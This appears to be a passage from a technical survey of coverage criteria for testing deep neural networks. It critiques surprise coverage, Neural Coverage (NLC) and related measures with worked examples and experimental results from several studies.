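Supporters of surprise can reply that it has a different purpose from uncertainty. Uncertainty scores find inputs on which the network has low confidence, while novelty is meant to find inputs that the network gets wrong with high confidence, as it might for the trace (3, 10) in the earlier example. Such errors exist, and Liu and colleagues name them as a weakness of methods that rely on output probabilities.

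Two earlier results give this reply some support. Density detected attacked images that Feinman and colleagues' uncertainty measure missed, and Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis distance recognised house numbers better than the top probability did. However, the first result depends on an attack and the second concerns inputs that have no correct class, so neither shows that novelty finds confident errors on ordinary inputs.

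The rankings in the studies above can't show whether novelty adds anything to uncertainty, because a score that ranks errors poorly on its own can still be very useful alongside another. Suppose a network misclassifies 500 of 10,000 images. The 1,000 images it is least certain about include 400 of the errors, and the 9,000 it is more confident about include the other 100. The 200 most novel images are all among those 9,000 and include 80 of their 100 errors. Otherwise, neither score is related to the errors.

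| Ordering | Errors in the first 1,200 images | APFD |
|---|---|---|
| By novelty alone | about 123 | 57% |
| By uncertainty alone | about 402 | 85% |
| The 1,000 uncertain images, then the 200 novel ones | 480 | 92% |

With the same amount of labelling, the third ordering reveals almost 80 more errors than uncertainty alone. Novelty would seem nearly useless if only the first two orderings were compared.

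A novelty score may rank errors well only because uncertain inputs also tend to be novel, in which case it adds nothing to prediction uncertainty. We can't tell from DSA's APFD of 92.5% on MNIST how much of its success comes from errors that DeepGini would also have found.

The direct test is whether novelty predicts errors among inputs of equal uncertainty. A researcher would group a labelled test set into narrow bands of top probability, such as 0.98 to 0.99, and calculate the ROC-AUC for predicting errors from the surprise score within each band. Values near 0.5 in every band would mean that novelty adds nothing to the top probability, while values well above 0.5 in the most confident bands would support the defenders of surprise.

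The bands must be narrow, or differences in uncertainty within a band could produce the effect. Repeating the calculation within each predicted class would also rule out differences between classes as the cause. MNIST would be a poor choice of data because networks trained on it make fewer than 100 errors on the test set, and only a few of those would be confident. CIFAR-100 or ImageNet would provide enough errors, and training several networks would show whether the result depends on the training run.

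The 2022 study and the comparisons by Liu and by Zhang and their colleagues rank inputs by one surprise score at a time, so they don't hold uncertainty fixed. *MetaSel*'s own method comes closer, because it trains a small network to predict errors from the final scores of the original and fine-tuned networks together with ODIN, a measure of how well an input fits each network's training data. *MetaSel* reports that each of these features improved the predictions. But ODIN is calculated from the network's output after a slight change to the input, so the result doesn't show that the novelty of a hidden trace would help.

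Liu and colleagues' own method also shows that the final class probabilities don't contain everything that helps to predict an error. It compares the final network's probabilities with those of up to 30 versions saved during training, and gives a higher score to inputs whose probabilities changed more. Combined with the gap between the top two class probabilities, this score beat DeepGini on 13 of the 14 networks. On one film review classifier, the RAUC over the whole test set was 0.725 for DeepGini, 0.844 for the combined score and 0.728 for DSA, so DSA captured almost none of the additional information on this network.

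## Surprise coverage as a measure of a whole test suite

LSA, DSA and MDSA each score a single input. To grade a whole suite, Kim and colleagues proposed surprise coverage, which measures how much of the surprise scale the suite's inputs reach. It is based on their premise that a good suite ranges from familiar to unfamiliar inputs. The calculation doesn't use labels, so a suite can have high surprise coverage before anyone has checked whether the network's predictions are right.

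### The formula

The tester chooses a lower bound $L$, an upper bound $U$ and a number $n$, and divides the range between the bounds into $n$ intervals of equal width, called buckets. The surprise coverage of a suite $X$ is the share of buckets that contain the score of at least one input:

$$b_i = \left(L + \tfrac{U-L}{n}(i-1),\; L + \tfrac{U-L}{n}\,i\right], \qquad SC(X) = \frac{|\{b_i : SA(x) \in b_i \text{ for some } x \in X\}|}{n}$$

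Each bucket includes its upper end but not its lower end. So with DSA and a lower bound of 0, an input whose trace exactly matches a training trace of its predicted class fills no bucket. Inputs that score above $U$ don't fill one either.

Suppose a tester uses DSA with bounds of 0 and 2 and ten buckets, so that each bucket is 0.2 wide. One suite has 1,000 inputs with scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.4. Another has only ten inputs, with scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and so on up to 1.9. The table shows their coverage with these settings and two others:

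| Settings | 1,000 familiar inputs | Ten spread-out inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound 2, ten buckets | 20% | 100% |
| Upper bound 4, ten buckets | 10% | 50% |
| Upper bound 2, 1,000 buckets | 20% | 1% |

Doubling the upper bound halves both coverage values, although neither suite has changed. The halving is only approximate for a suite that fills an odd number of buckets. Increasing the number of buckets reverses the ranking of the two suites.

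### One bucket per input

An input has only one score, so it can fill only one bucket. With the 1,000 buckets that Kim and colleagues used, 100 inputs can cover at most 10%, however varied they are. Even if each input is equally likely to fall into any of $n$ buckets, a suite of $m$ inputs covers on average $1 - (1 - 1/n)^m$ of them. For 1,000 buckets, that is 9.5% with 100 inputs, 63% with 1,000 and more than 99.99% with 10,000. Comparing the coverage of two suites is therefore fair only if they are the same size.

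A single test can execute hundreds of statements, so a few well-chosen tests can reach high statement coverage. An input fills at most one surprise bucket, a difference that Kim and colleagues acknowledge. This makes it trivial to shrink a suite without lowering its surprise coverage, by keeping one input per filled bucket. In 2018, the 10,000 ordinary MNIST test images filled 460 buckets, a DSA coverage of 46.0%. A tester could have deleted the other 9,540 images without changing the figure. The network misclassified 69 of the 10,000 images, and a tester relying only on this measure would have no reason to favor keeping those.

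A bucket with one input counts as much toward coverage as a bucket with 5,000. The measure also reduces each trace to a single number. A 7 with a crossbar, a blurred 4 and a 2 with a scratch across it could all have a DSA of 0.75 and fill the same bucket, although they test the network in different ways. But ten increasingly blurred copies of the same 4 could fill ten buckets. Criteria based on a layer's joint distribution are meant to avoid this loss of information.

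### Choosing the bounds

Kim and colleagues chose the bounds by hand for each network. In 2018 the range always started at zero, which excluded negative LSA values. Low values belong to familiar inputs, so on any network with negative scores the measure ignored the most familiar part of the suite. The 2023 version added the lower bound. These are the LSA ranges in the two papers and the coverage of the ordinary test images:

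| Network | Range, 2018 | Coverage, 2018 | Range, 2023 | Coverage, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 to 2,000 | 29.5% | −180 to 2,000 | 34.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 to 100 | 46.2% | −200 to 400 | 34.3% |
| Dave-2 | 0 to 150 | 30.0% | 0 to 80 | 38.8% |
| Chauffeur | 0 to 5 | 48.9% | −70 to 0 | 47.2% |

The Chauffeur figures are almost the same, but the two ranges don't overlap. Both papers used a publicly available, pretrained Chauffeur network and the same layer. If the images also had the same scores both times, the 2018 figure described only the most surprising images and the 2023 figure described only the rest.

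The researchers may also have used fewer than the stated 1,000 buckets for Dave-2. Its 2018 coverage figures, with and without altered images, are 30%, 42%, 42% and 76%, and all four would be unlikely to be whole percentages with 1,000 buckets.

Weiss and Tonella took the upper bound from the suite itself when they used surprise coverage to order tests. This avoids an arbitrary choice, but it would not work for grading a suite. In the example, the upper bound for the 1,000 familiar inputs would be 0.4 and they would cover all ten buckets, so the measure would no longer show that the suite contains nothing unfamiliar.

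### Validation with adversarial inputs

To validate surprise coverage, Kim and colleagues started with the ordinary test images and added 1,000 attacked images from each of five attacks in turn. They compared its growth with that of four neuron-based criteria. Two of these count activations outside the training range: neuron boundary coverage at both ends and strong neuron activation coverage only at the upper end. Kim and colleagues got these percentages on MNIST in 2018:

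| Criterion | Test images | + FGSM | + BIM-A | + BIM-B | + JSMA | + C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise coverage, DSA | 46.0 | 56.1 | 65.0 | 67.2 | 70.9 | 72.3 |
| Surprise coverage, LSA | 29.5 | 34.9 | 37.1 | 56.3 | 61.9 | 62.0 |
| Neuron coverage | 42.7 | 42.7 | 43.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 | 45.5 |
| k-multisection | 68.4 | 71.0 | 72.2 | 75.8 | 77.3 | 77.4 |
| Neuron boundary | 6.5 | 14.5 | 16.4 | 36.1 | 38.0 | 43.5 |
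| Strong neuron activation | 10.9 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 53.3 | 57.3 | 57.3 |

In 2023, with a newly trained network, DSA coverage rose from 46.0% to 74.2%. On CIFAR-100 it rose only from 62.6% to 67.8%.

A rise in coverage is weak evidence, because none of these criteria can fall when a suite grows. Adding ordinary images would probably raise coverage somewhat too. Neither paper includes a control that adds 5,000 new ordinary images, which would show how much of the rise came from the attacks. Kim and colleagues mark increases of less than 0.1 percentage points as negligible, a threshold they admit is arbitrary. With 1,000 buckets, a single image in a previously empty bucket is enough to reach it.

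The order of the attacks also matters. The C&W images came last and raised DSA coverage by only 1.4 points, but the earlier attacks may already have filled the buckets that the C&W images would have reached.

Kim and colleagues concluded that surprise coverage correlates with all the neuron-based criteria except plain neuron coverage. They based this on how coverage rose as inputs were added, and gave no correlation coefficients. Because adding inputs can never lower coverage, the criteria will always appear to agree to some extent, so the size of each rise is more informative. On CIFAR-10, adding the BIM-B images raised strong neuron activation coverage by 33 points in 2018 and 42 points in 2023. LSA coverage rose by only 2 points in 2018 but by 39 in 2023, when the researchers used a deeper layer and a much higher upper bound. The agreement between the two criteria therefore seems to have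 depended on the settings.

### Agreement with disputed criteria

Kim and colleagues say they want surprise coverage to agree with the other criteria because it might otherwise be measuring something other than the diversity of the inputs. This precaution is sensible, since they would have had to explain why if surprise coverage had stayed flat while every other criterion rose.

Agreement with neuron-based criteria can't show that surprise coverage is a good measure, because Kim and colleagues proposed it on the grounds that those criteria are inadequate. If the criteria respond to side effects of an attack, surprise coverage could agree with them by responding to the same side effects. If it agreed with them perfectly, it would also be redundant.

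A more direct check is to compare surprise coverage with the diversity of the images themselves. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, measured diversity without using the network under test. They passed each image through VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet, and collected the resulting feature vectors as the rows of a matrix $V$. The geometric diversity of the set is

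$$G = \det(VV^{\top})$$

which is the squared volume that the vectors span. Two images with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a diversity of 1. If the second vector is (1, 0.1), it points in almost the same direction as the first, and the diversity falls to 0.01.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested this measure by taking sets of 100 images from a single class and replacing some of them with images from a second class, then a third, and so on up to ten. Geometric diversity rose with every added class. But on unaltered images, they found no correlation between diversity and coverage criteria, including surprise coverage based on LSA and DSA. The risk that worried Kim and colleagues therefore seems real, at least if diversity means variety in what the images show.

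### Ordering tests by the coverage they add

A measure of a test suite can still be useful if it helps a tester choose inputs. In their 2022 comparison, Weiss and Tonella ordered tests greedily by surprise coverage, each time picking a test that filled a new bucket. This tended to work worse than sorting the tests by raw surprise.

Their paper is inconsistent about the size of the difference. It calls the coverage orderings "just mildly inferior" in one place, but elsewhere gives the orderings an APFD of roughly 65% on ordinary MNIST. Raw DSA reached 92.5% and raw LSA 87.5% on the same images.

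The larger difference is plausible. With 1,000 buckets, at most 1,000 of the 10,000 images can add coverage, so the criterion leaves at least 9,000 unordered. Suppose the first 500 images fill all the buckets that the test set can reach, and the rest follow in random order. If about 35% of the errors are among those 500, the APFD is 65%.

Spreading the tests across buckets also delays finding errors, because a greedy ordering takes one image from each low-surprise bucket before it takes a second from any high-surprise bucket.

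However, this experiment isn't a fair test of whether variety helps. APFD counts each misclassified image as a separate fault, so 50 images that expose the same weakness count as 50 faults. If a varied suite has an advantage, it should be in the number of different weaknesses it finds.

### Coverage and distinct faults

To test for that advantage, Aghababaeyan and colleagues first needed a way to count faults, since a misclassified image can't be traced to a faulty line of code. They clustered the images that each network misclassified by their VGG-16 features and their true and predicted classes, and counted each cluster as one fault. They found between 85 and 187 faults in each of six combinations of network and dataset.

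To check whether the clusters were meaningful, they retrained two CIFAR-10 networks, adding 85% of the images in one cluster to the original training data. The retrained networks correctly classified about two thirds of that cluster's remaining images, but fewer than a third of the images in other clusters. The clusters therefore partly reflect the causes of errors, though retraining on one also fixed some errors in the others.

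They then drew 60 random sets of unaltered test images for each of five sizes from 100 to 1,000. For each size, they calculated the rank correlation between a set's coverage or diversity and the number of faults it revealed. Fixing the size is essential, since larger sets have both more coverage and more faults. The table gives the lowest and highest correlation over the five sizes for three of the networks:

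| Network | Geometric diversity | Surprise coverage, LSA | Surprise coverage, DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 12 layers | 0.25 to 0.32 | −0.05 to 0.08 | −0.08 to 0.24 |
| MNIST, LeNet-1 | 0.28 to 0.39 | −0.06 to 0.23 | −0.25 to 0.17 |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-4 | 0.26 to 0.32 | 0.07 to 0.14 | −0.19 to 0.15 |

The correlations for DSA coverage are scattered around zero, and those for LSA coverage are mostly positive but small. With 60 sets, a correlation must exceed about 0.25 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the experiment could easily miss a true correlation of 0.1. On a second MNIST network, the correlations for surprise coverage reached about 0.3 at individual sizes, but with no consistent pattern.

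Aghababaeyan and colleagues conclude that existing coverage criteria are a poor guide to finding faults and that geometric diversity is much better. The second conclusion needs some caution, because a correlation of 0.3 means diversity accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the sets' fault ranks. Diversity and the fault clusters are also both computed from VGG-16 features, which could favour diversity. To address this, they clustered all the test images, whether classified correctly or not, and found no significant positive correlation between the number of these clusters in a set and its faults. This makes the problem less likely but doesn't rule it out, because they didn't repeat the comparison with faults defined by other features.

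The design may also understate what surprise coverage can do. Random sets of 200 images from one test set probably have similar coverage, which makes any correlation with coverage hard to detect. Building sets with low, medium and high surprise coverage would avoid this problem. The MNIST networks were also unusually inaccurate, at 84.5% and 87.85% compared with more than 99% for Kim and colleagues' networks, so their errors, and the surprise scores of those errors, may not be typical.

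In earlier studies of coverage criteria in general, reviewed by Aghababaeyan and colleagues, coverage correlated with the number of misclassified images only when the test sets included adversarial examples. In another study they review, retraining on inputs that increased coverage did not make networks more robust to attacks. These results are also a reason to doubt validations that rely on adversarial inputs, including the one for surprise coverage.

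### Detecting a suite of familiar inputs

The best argument for surprise coverage is that it can reveal when a suite contains only familiar inputs. In the first example, a coverage of 20% suggests that the suite has hardly tested the network on anything unlike its training data. A tester who saw only that the network was 99% accurate on those 1,000 familiar inputs might conclude that it works well. The empty buckets also show which levels of surprise are missing.

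A low coverage figure is a useful warning only if the tester fixed the bounds before looking at the suite and the suite is large enough that its size doesn't explain the figure. Comparing the suite with a random sample of ordinary inputs of the same size would help to show whether size is the explanation. A histogram of the scores shows the same problem, along with how many inputs lie at each level, which the coverage figure leaves out.

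### What a claim of sufficient testing would need

A high figure is harder to interpret because a bucket of surprise scores can easily contain both correct and incorrect predictions. If the network gets 10% of the inputs in a bucket wrong, a single random test from that bucket has a 90% chance of passing. By contrast, according to Aghababaeyan and colleagues, testers of ordinary software rely on coverage partly because they assume that inputs covering the same code either all fail or all pass. One test could then stand for the rest.

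It takes about 300 random tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the error rate in a bucket is below 1%, because $0.99^{300}$ is just under 0.05. Testing 1,000 buckets this way would require 300,000 labelled inputs, while ten buckets would require 3,000. Supporting a claim about error rates therefore requires fewer buckets with many tests in each, but surprise coverage does not increase after the first test in a bucket.

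The tester would also need to know how often inputs from each bucket occur in use. If bucket $i$ receives a share $w_i$ of real inputs and the network gets a share $r_i$ of them wrong, the overall error rate is

$$r = \sum_i w_i r_i$$

Suppose 98% of real inputs have a DSA below 0.4 and an error rate of 1%, while the other 2% have an error rate of 20%. The familiar inputs then contribute 0.98 percentage points to the overall error rate and the unfamiliar ones 0.4. Surprise coverage gives every bucket the same weight, so the eight upper buckets together count four times as much as the two lower ones. This weighting could be justified if errors on rare inputs do much more harm, but the tester would have to argue for it.

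Finally, people would have to check that inputs near the upper bound still belong to the network's task. Otherwise, 100% coverage might require images the network will never have to handle, or leave out rare images that it will encounter.

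## Layer-wise distributional coverage criteria

To account for combinations of activations, layer-wise distributional criteria grade a test suite by how the activations in a whole layer vary together. Neuron coverage can't show a tester which combinations a suite produces because it examines each neuron separately, and surprise coverage can't because it reduces each trace to a single number. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021; presented at ICSE 2023) proposed the main example, Neural Coverage (NLC).

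### Two suites that neuron counts can't separate

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and two suites of four inputs produce these traces:

- Suite A: (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3)
- Suite B: (0, 2), (1, 0), (2, 3), (3, 1)

In both suites, each neuron takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. Neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage depend only on the values that individual neurons take, so they give both suites the same score, whatever the threshold or number of sections.

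Each neuron has a variance of 1.25 in both suites, but the covariance of the two neurons differs. Covariance is the average product of the neurons' deviations from their means, which are both 1.5 here. It is 1.25 in suite A, where the neurons always rise together, and 0 in suite B.

NLC averages the absolute values of all entries in a layer's covariance matrix and adds up the results for all layers. If layer $l$ has $m_l$ neurons and $s_{ij}$ is the covariance of neurons $i$ and $j$ over the test suite (or the variance, if $i = j$), then

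$$NLC = \sum_l \frac{1}{m_l^2} \sum_{i=1}^{m_l} \sum_{j=1}^{m_l} |s_{ij}|$$

Suite A scores 1.25 and suite B scores 0.625, so NLC breaks the tie. But it is debatable whether suite A should score higher. Its traces all lie on one line, and the second neuron only repeats the first, while the traces of suite B are scattered over the plane. Yuan and colleagues regard a covariance as a measure of spread along the direction in which two neurons vary together. Suite A has twice the variance of suite B in that direction, but none at right angles to it.

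The score favors correlated neurons much more strongly in large layers. A layer of 128 neurons, each with a variance of 1, scores 1/128 if the neurons vary independently and 1 if they all rise and fall in unison.

### The eight requirements

Yuan and colleagues derived NLC from eight requirements for a coverage criterion:

| Requirement | How NLC addresses it |
|---|---|
| Describe continuous activations precisely | It uses variances instead of thresholds |
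| Characterise correlations between neurons | It includes covariances |
| Analyse how a layer's activations are distributed | The covariance matrix describes the shape of the distribution |
| Take density into account | Activations in sparse outer regions raise the variance |
| Allow the use of training data | The covariance matrix can start from the training traces |
| Run as matrix operations | Graphics processors can calculate covariances quickly |
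| Update cheaply when new tests arrive | The tester doesn't need to revisit old tests |
| Have no settings to tune | There are no thresholds or buckets |

NLC is the only criterion that meets all eight requirements, according to the ratings in the paper that proposed it. Some of these ratings are generous. For instance, a covariance matrix captures little about density. A neuron whose activations cluster at −1 and 1 has the same variance as one whose activations follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, although the first is never near 0 and the second usually is.

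They also rate MDSA-based surprise coverage as failing to capture correlations. But MDSA itself does respond to correlations, and that information is lost only when surprise coverage reduces the scores to a count of filled buckets.

### Updating the covariance

A tester can update NLC without storing old traces. Suppose $n$ earlier inputs have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ in some layer, and $n'$ new inputs have mean $\mu'$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma'$. The combined covariance is

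$$\Sigma_{new} = \frac{n\Sigma + n'\Sigma'}{n+n'} + \frac{n n'(\mu-\mu')(\mu-\mu')^{\top}}{(n+n')^2}$$

The first term averages the spread within the two groups, and the second adds the spread between their means. For 10,000 CIFAR-10 images on ResNet50, NLC took 4.4 seconds, compared with 14.3 seconds for surprise coverage based on MDSA and 432.5 seconds for surprise coverage based on DSA.

Adding inputs to a test suite can reduce the covariance of its activations. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, give the example of a neuron with activations of −10 and 10, whose variance is 100. Adding inputs with activations of −5 and 5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so the larger suite scores worse. Activations at the extremes raise the variance, while those near the mean lower it. A suite that filled the range from −10 to 10 evenly would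 score only about 33.

Yuan and colleagues knew that adding tests can lower the variance, and their program accepts an update only if it raises the score. The final score therefore depends on the order of the tests. If the inputs at −5 and 5 come first, the program accepts them with a variance of 25 and then accepts those at −10 and 10, for a final score of 62.5. If the inputs at −10 and 10 come first, it rejects the other pair and the score stays at 100.

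To measure how much input order affects NLC, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times and calculated NLC for each order. The lowest score was 0.8% to 4.2% below the highest on CIFAR-10, depending on the network, and 7.5% to 10.4% below on ImageNet. A tester comparing two suites whose scores differ by 5% would therefore have to check that input order doesn't explain the difference.

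NLC also has no upper limit, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop testing. Yuan and colleagues accept this and advise developers to maximize the score.

### Which layer and which summary

NLC adds up the scores of all layers, which avoids having to choose one layer, a choice that strongly affects surprise scores. However, layers with large activations dominate the total. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in every network they tried. They recommend reporting each layer separately, although one suite may then score higher than another in some layers and lower in others.

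They would also replace the sum of absolute covariances with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume that the traces occupy. In the two-neuron example, the determinant is 0 for suite A and 1.56 for suite B, which reverses the ranking. The determinant takes longer to compute than the sum, and it is zero whenever the matrix has no inverse. A suite of 100 inputs would therefore score 0 in a layer of 128 neurons, however varied the inputs were. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues acknowledge that the determinant can also fall when a suite grows.

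Kim and Yoo, two of this critique's five authors, also invented surprise adequacy, which Yuan and colleagues had criticised. However, the critique's arithmetic is easy to check, and the shuffling experiment doesn't depend on a preference for either measure.

### Spread and novelty

NLC measures how far a suite's traces spread, while surprise measures how far each trace lies from the training data. Suppose a layer has one neuron, and the training data consists of two class A inputs with activation −5 and two class B inputs with activation 5. One suite contains copies of these four inputs. Another contains four nearly identical inputs that the network classifies as B, with activations of 19.9, 20, 20 and 20.1.

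| | Copies of the training inputs | Four inputs near 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance, equal to NLC here | 25 | 0.005 |
| DSA of each input | 0 | about 1.5 |
| Surprise coverage, ten buckets from 0 to 2 | 0% | 10% |
| Rise in NLC if it starts from the training data | 0 | 87.5 |

The first suite has a large spread and no novelty. The second is the reverse, and its surprise coverage is low only because all four inputs fall into the same bucket.

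The last row shows that the distinction depends on how the tester uses NLC. If the covariance starts from the training traces, a suite can raise NLC only by changing the spread that the training data already has. Copies of training inputs then add nothing, while unfamiliar inputs far from the training mean add a lot. For classifiers, Yuan and colleagues report how much each suite increased coverage over the training data, so their figures combine spread with a kind of novelty.

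### Varied images and noisy copies

For their first experiment, Yuan and colleagues compared each ordinary test set with two artificial sets. They made both by adding random noise to copies of 100 test images. The first set was the same size as the test set, and the second was ten times as large. For film reviews, they shuffled the words of 100 reviews instead. They argued that the original test set is the most diverse and should score highest, followed by the larger artificial set.

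| Criterion, network and data | Test set | Larger set of copies | Smaller set of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLC, ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| NLC, ResNet50, ImageNet | 6,006 | 113 | 11 |
| NLC, text network, film reviews | 1,280 | 133 | 11 |
| New DSA buckets, ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 146 | 426 | 307 |
| New LSA buckets, ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 44 | 69 | 83 |

NLC gave the expected order on all seven combinations of network and data. Surprise coverage usually scored the noisy copies higher than the test set. The measure is working as intended here, since noise makes an image less like the training data, but the result supports the view that surprise coverage doesn't measure variety.

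Suite size also affects NLC. In five of the seven combinations, the larger set of copies scored between eight and twelve times as high as the smaller one, although both came from only 100 originals. The starting covariance is one likely reason, because the update formula gives a small suite little weight against a large training set, so a larger suite of the same kind can change the result more.

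An experiment with image generators better separates the effect of variety from that of size. Yuan and colleagues gave BigGAN, a network that produces images of a requested class, either a tenth of the original inputs for every class or half of the inputs, covering only half of the classes. For the CIFAR-10 generator, NLC was 654 for the first suite and 281 for the second, although the second had five times as many inputs. Most of the other criteria were higher for the larger suite.

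Kim, Humbatova and colleagues reject the assumed ranking of the noisy copies because diversity depends on how one measures it. Using histograms of activations, they found that noisy copies of 100 well-chosen images had a divergence from the full test set of only 0.00008, compared with 0.011 for copies of 100 images from a single cluster. But histograms of single activations can't be used to compare joint behaviour, since suites A and B have identical histograms.

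### Altered inputs and errors

Because adversarial images expose errors, Yuan and colleagues also expected them to score higher than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet50, the ordinary test set raised NLC by 1.0. Adversarial versions of the training images raised it by 2.4 when made with Carlini and Wagner's attack and by 22.9 when made with projected gradient descent, a stronger relative of the basic iterative method. However, there were about five times as many adversarial images as test images.

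One experiment tested whether criteria respond to errors or only to altered pixels. It applied the same kinds of change to 1,000 test images but kept only changes that left the prediction intact. The images altered by projected gradient descent filled 463 new DSA buckets, while the full test set of 10,000 filled only 146. This is direct evidence that alterations that cause no errors can raise surprise coverage.

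NLC gave the 1,000 altered images lower scores than the test set, which Yuan and colleagues take as a sign that NLC reflects errors. This comparison is hard to interpret because the altered set had only a tenth as many inputs. Its scores were 3% to 19% of the test set's, depending on the network and attack. With suites of equal size, NLC might score altered images higher than ordinary ones, at least on the networks at the upper end of that range.

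Kim, Humbatova and colleagues dispute the assumption that images with unchanged predictions make a weak test set. They generated 101 faulty networks with DeepCrime, a tool that plants typical developer mistakes in the training program. A test suite "kills" a faulty network if its results distinguish that network from the original. The ordinary CIFAR-10 test set killed 44 of the networks, and a version altered without changing the predictions killed 46. The difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, but they were not clearly worse.

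### Using NLC to generate tests

NLC's strongest results come from a search for new test images. Yuan and colleagues started with 1,000 test images and repeatedly changed their brightness, position, texture and other properties. Their program kept a changed image only if it passed a check on the size of the change and raised the chosen criterion. Kept images became starting points for further changes. Each search ended after 10,000 rounds or six hours. These are the results for ResNet50:

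| Guide | CIFAR-10: errors / images kept | ImageNet: errors / images kept | ImageNet: classes among the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random changes, no checks) | 4,730 / 10,000 | 6,448 / 10,000 | 595 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,063 / 1,817 | 3,309 / 4,157 | 672 |
| Surprise coverage, LSA | 73 / 93 | 7,246 / 10,000 | 700 |
| Surprise coverage, DSA | 743 / 889 | 24 / 31 | 17 |
| NLC | 8,716 / 10,000 | 9,975 / 10,000 | 732 |

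NLC found the most errors on both datasets. Its images were also the most natural by two automatic measures, one that compares generated images with real ones and one that rates how recognisable they are. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, who criticise most of the paper, call this part of the evaluation properly designed, though they did not repeat it.

NLC leads partly because more images are kept with it. An image counts if it raises the NLC score by any amount, while surprise coverage rises only when an image fills a new bucket. DSA was also too slow to evaluate many images in six hours. NLC is therefore better than DSA for a tester who wants thousands of failing images, but each image kept with it is only slightly more likely to fail. On CIFAR-10, the network misclassified 87% of the images kept with NLC and 84% of those kept with DSA.

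### Three other ways to measure joint behaviour

#### Importance-driven coverage

Importance-driven coverage considers combinations of activations, but only for the most influential neurons. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) finds these neurons by tracing a prediction backwards through the network. Each neuron receives a share of the credit in proportion to its activation multiplied by its connecting weight. For example, if only two neurons contribute to a sum in the next layer, one with an activation of 2 and a weight of 3 contributes 6, and one with an activation of 4 and a weight of 1 contributes 4. The first gets 60% of the credit despite its lower activation.

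The method adds up each neuron's credit over many inputs and keeps the few neurons with the highest totals, such as the top six. It then divides each of these neurons' training activations into clusters, choosing the number of clusters automatically. A test suite's coverage is the share of all possible cluster combinations that its inputs reach.

If the two neurons from the first example each have a low cluster (0 and 1) and a high cluster (2 and 3), suite A reaches only two of the four combinations, low–low and high–high, for 50% coverage. Suite B reaches all four. Importance-driven coverage therefore ranks suite B above suite A, the opposite of NLC's ranking.

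The number of combinations limits the method to a few neurons. With two clusters each, six neurons have 64 combinations, but the 84 neurons of one small digit classifier would have about $1.9 \times 10^{25}$.

To test whether the criterion responds to meaningful changes, Gerasimou and colleagues added noise either to the 2% of pixels that mattered most for a prediction or to the same number of random pixels. Adding images with noise in the important pixels to the original test set always gave higher coverage than adding images with noise in random pixels, but the difference was small. For one digit classifier with six important neurons, coverage was 65.8% with the important pixels altered and 64.2% with random ones. The result shows that the criterion is sensitive to the pixels the network uses, but it does not show that test sets with higher coverage find more faults.

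#### Causality-aware coverage

Covariance can't show whether two neurons vary together because one influences the other or because both respond to a third. Ji, Ma and colleagues introduced causality-aware coverage in *CC*, which uses statistical independence tests to infer which neurons influence which later ones. A suite scores higher if it reveals more new causal relations.

*DL_CC*, Ji's accompanying software page, reports that the criterion outperformed earlier ones with moderate overhead. The experiments covered ordinary inputs, adversarial examples and backdoor inputs, which contain a hidden pattern that an attacker has trained the network to respond to. The last two kinds come from attacks, so success on them could again reflect sensitivity to the alteration. The inferred relations also depend on the test suite, and a statistical test can miss an influence if there are too few inputs.

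#### Input distribution coverage

*Input Distribution Coverage*, by Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, measures coverage with a variational autoencoder and does not use the tested network. The autoencoder is a network that learns to compress each input into a few numbers and reconstruct the input from them. These numbers are coordinates in the autoencoder's latent space, and each may correspond to a feature such as the slant or thickness of a digit.

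LESS Lab, which developed the method, describes a program that first rejects invalid inputs, then converts the rest into latent features and measures how many combinations of feature values the suite contains. With three features of four intervals each, there are three pairs of features and 16 combinations per pair, or 48 in total. Each input covers three of these combinations, one from each pair, so it can contribute to several targets at once, unlike an input under surprise coverage.

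Using an autoencoder to reject invalid inputs could exclude irrelevant inputs better than setting an upper bound on surprise, provided the autoencoder has learned rare but valid inputs well enough to keep them.

Dola's *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models* reports that the measure was more sensitive to feature diversity than the coverage criteria it was compared with. *CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) describes the same group's test generator, which searches the latent space for varied and rare inputs. The generator produced tests with more diverse features than existing generators did, and it was better at targeting rare inputs that expose faults.

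The score doesn't depend on the tested network, so it stays the same after retraining, which is convenient for comparing suites over time. But it can't show that a particular network treats two similar inputs very differently. The abbreviation IDC stands for both this score and importance-driven coverage, so a reported "IDC" figure can mean either.

### How the criteria compare now

Nobody has established a general ranking of these criteria. In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 89 papers and listed the relation between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open challenge. They also found that researchers evaluate their criteria in many different ways, and called for standard benchmarks and tools.

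*ADEPT* provides part of the tooling, but among the four criteria in this section it supports only input distribution coverage:

| Criterion | What raises the score | Uses the tested network | In ADEPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLC | Larger variances and covariances within layers | Yes | No |
| Importance-driven | New combinations of clusters in influential neurons | Yes | No |
| Causality-aware | New causal relations between neurons | Yes | No |
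| Input distribution | New combinations of latent features | No | Yes |

The framework can also calculate mutation scores, the share of deliberately damaged networks that a test suite detects. Researchers could use these scores to check whether suites with higher input distribution coverage detect more of the damaged networks. The paper describes the software but doesn't report such a comparison. Users must also train an autoencoder before they can measure input distribution coverage, which adds work for any new kind of data.

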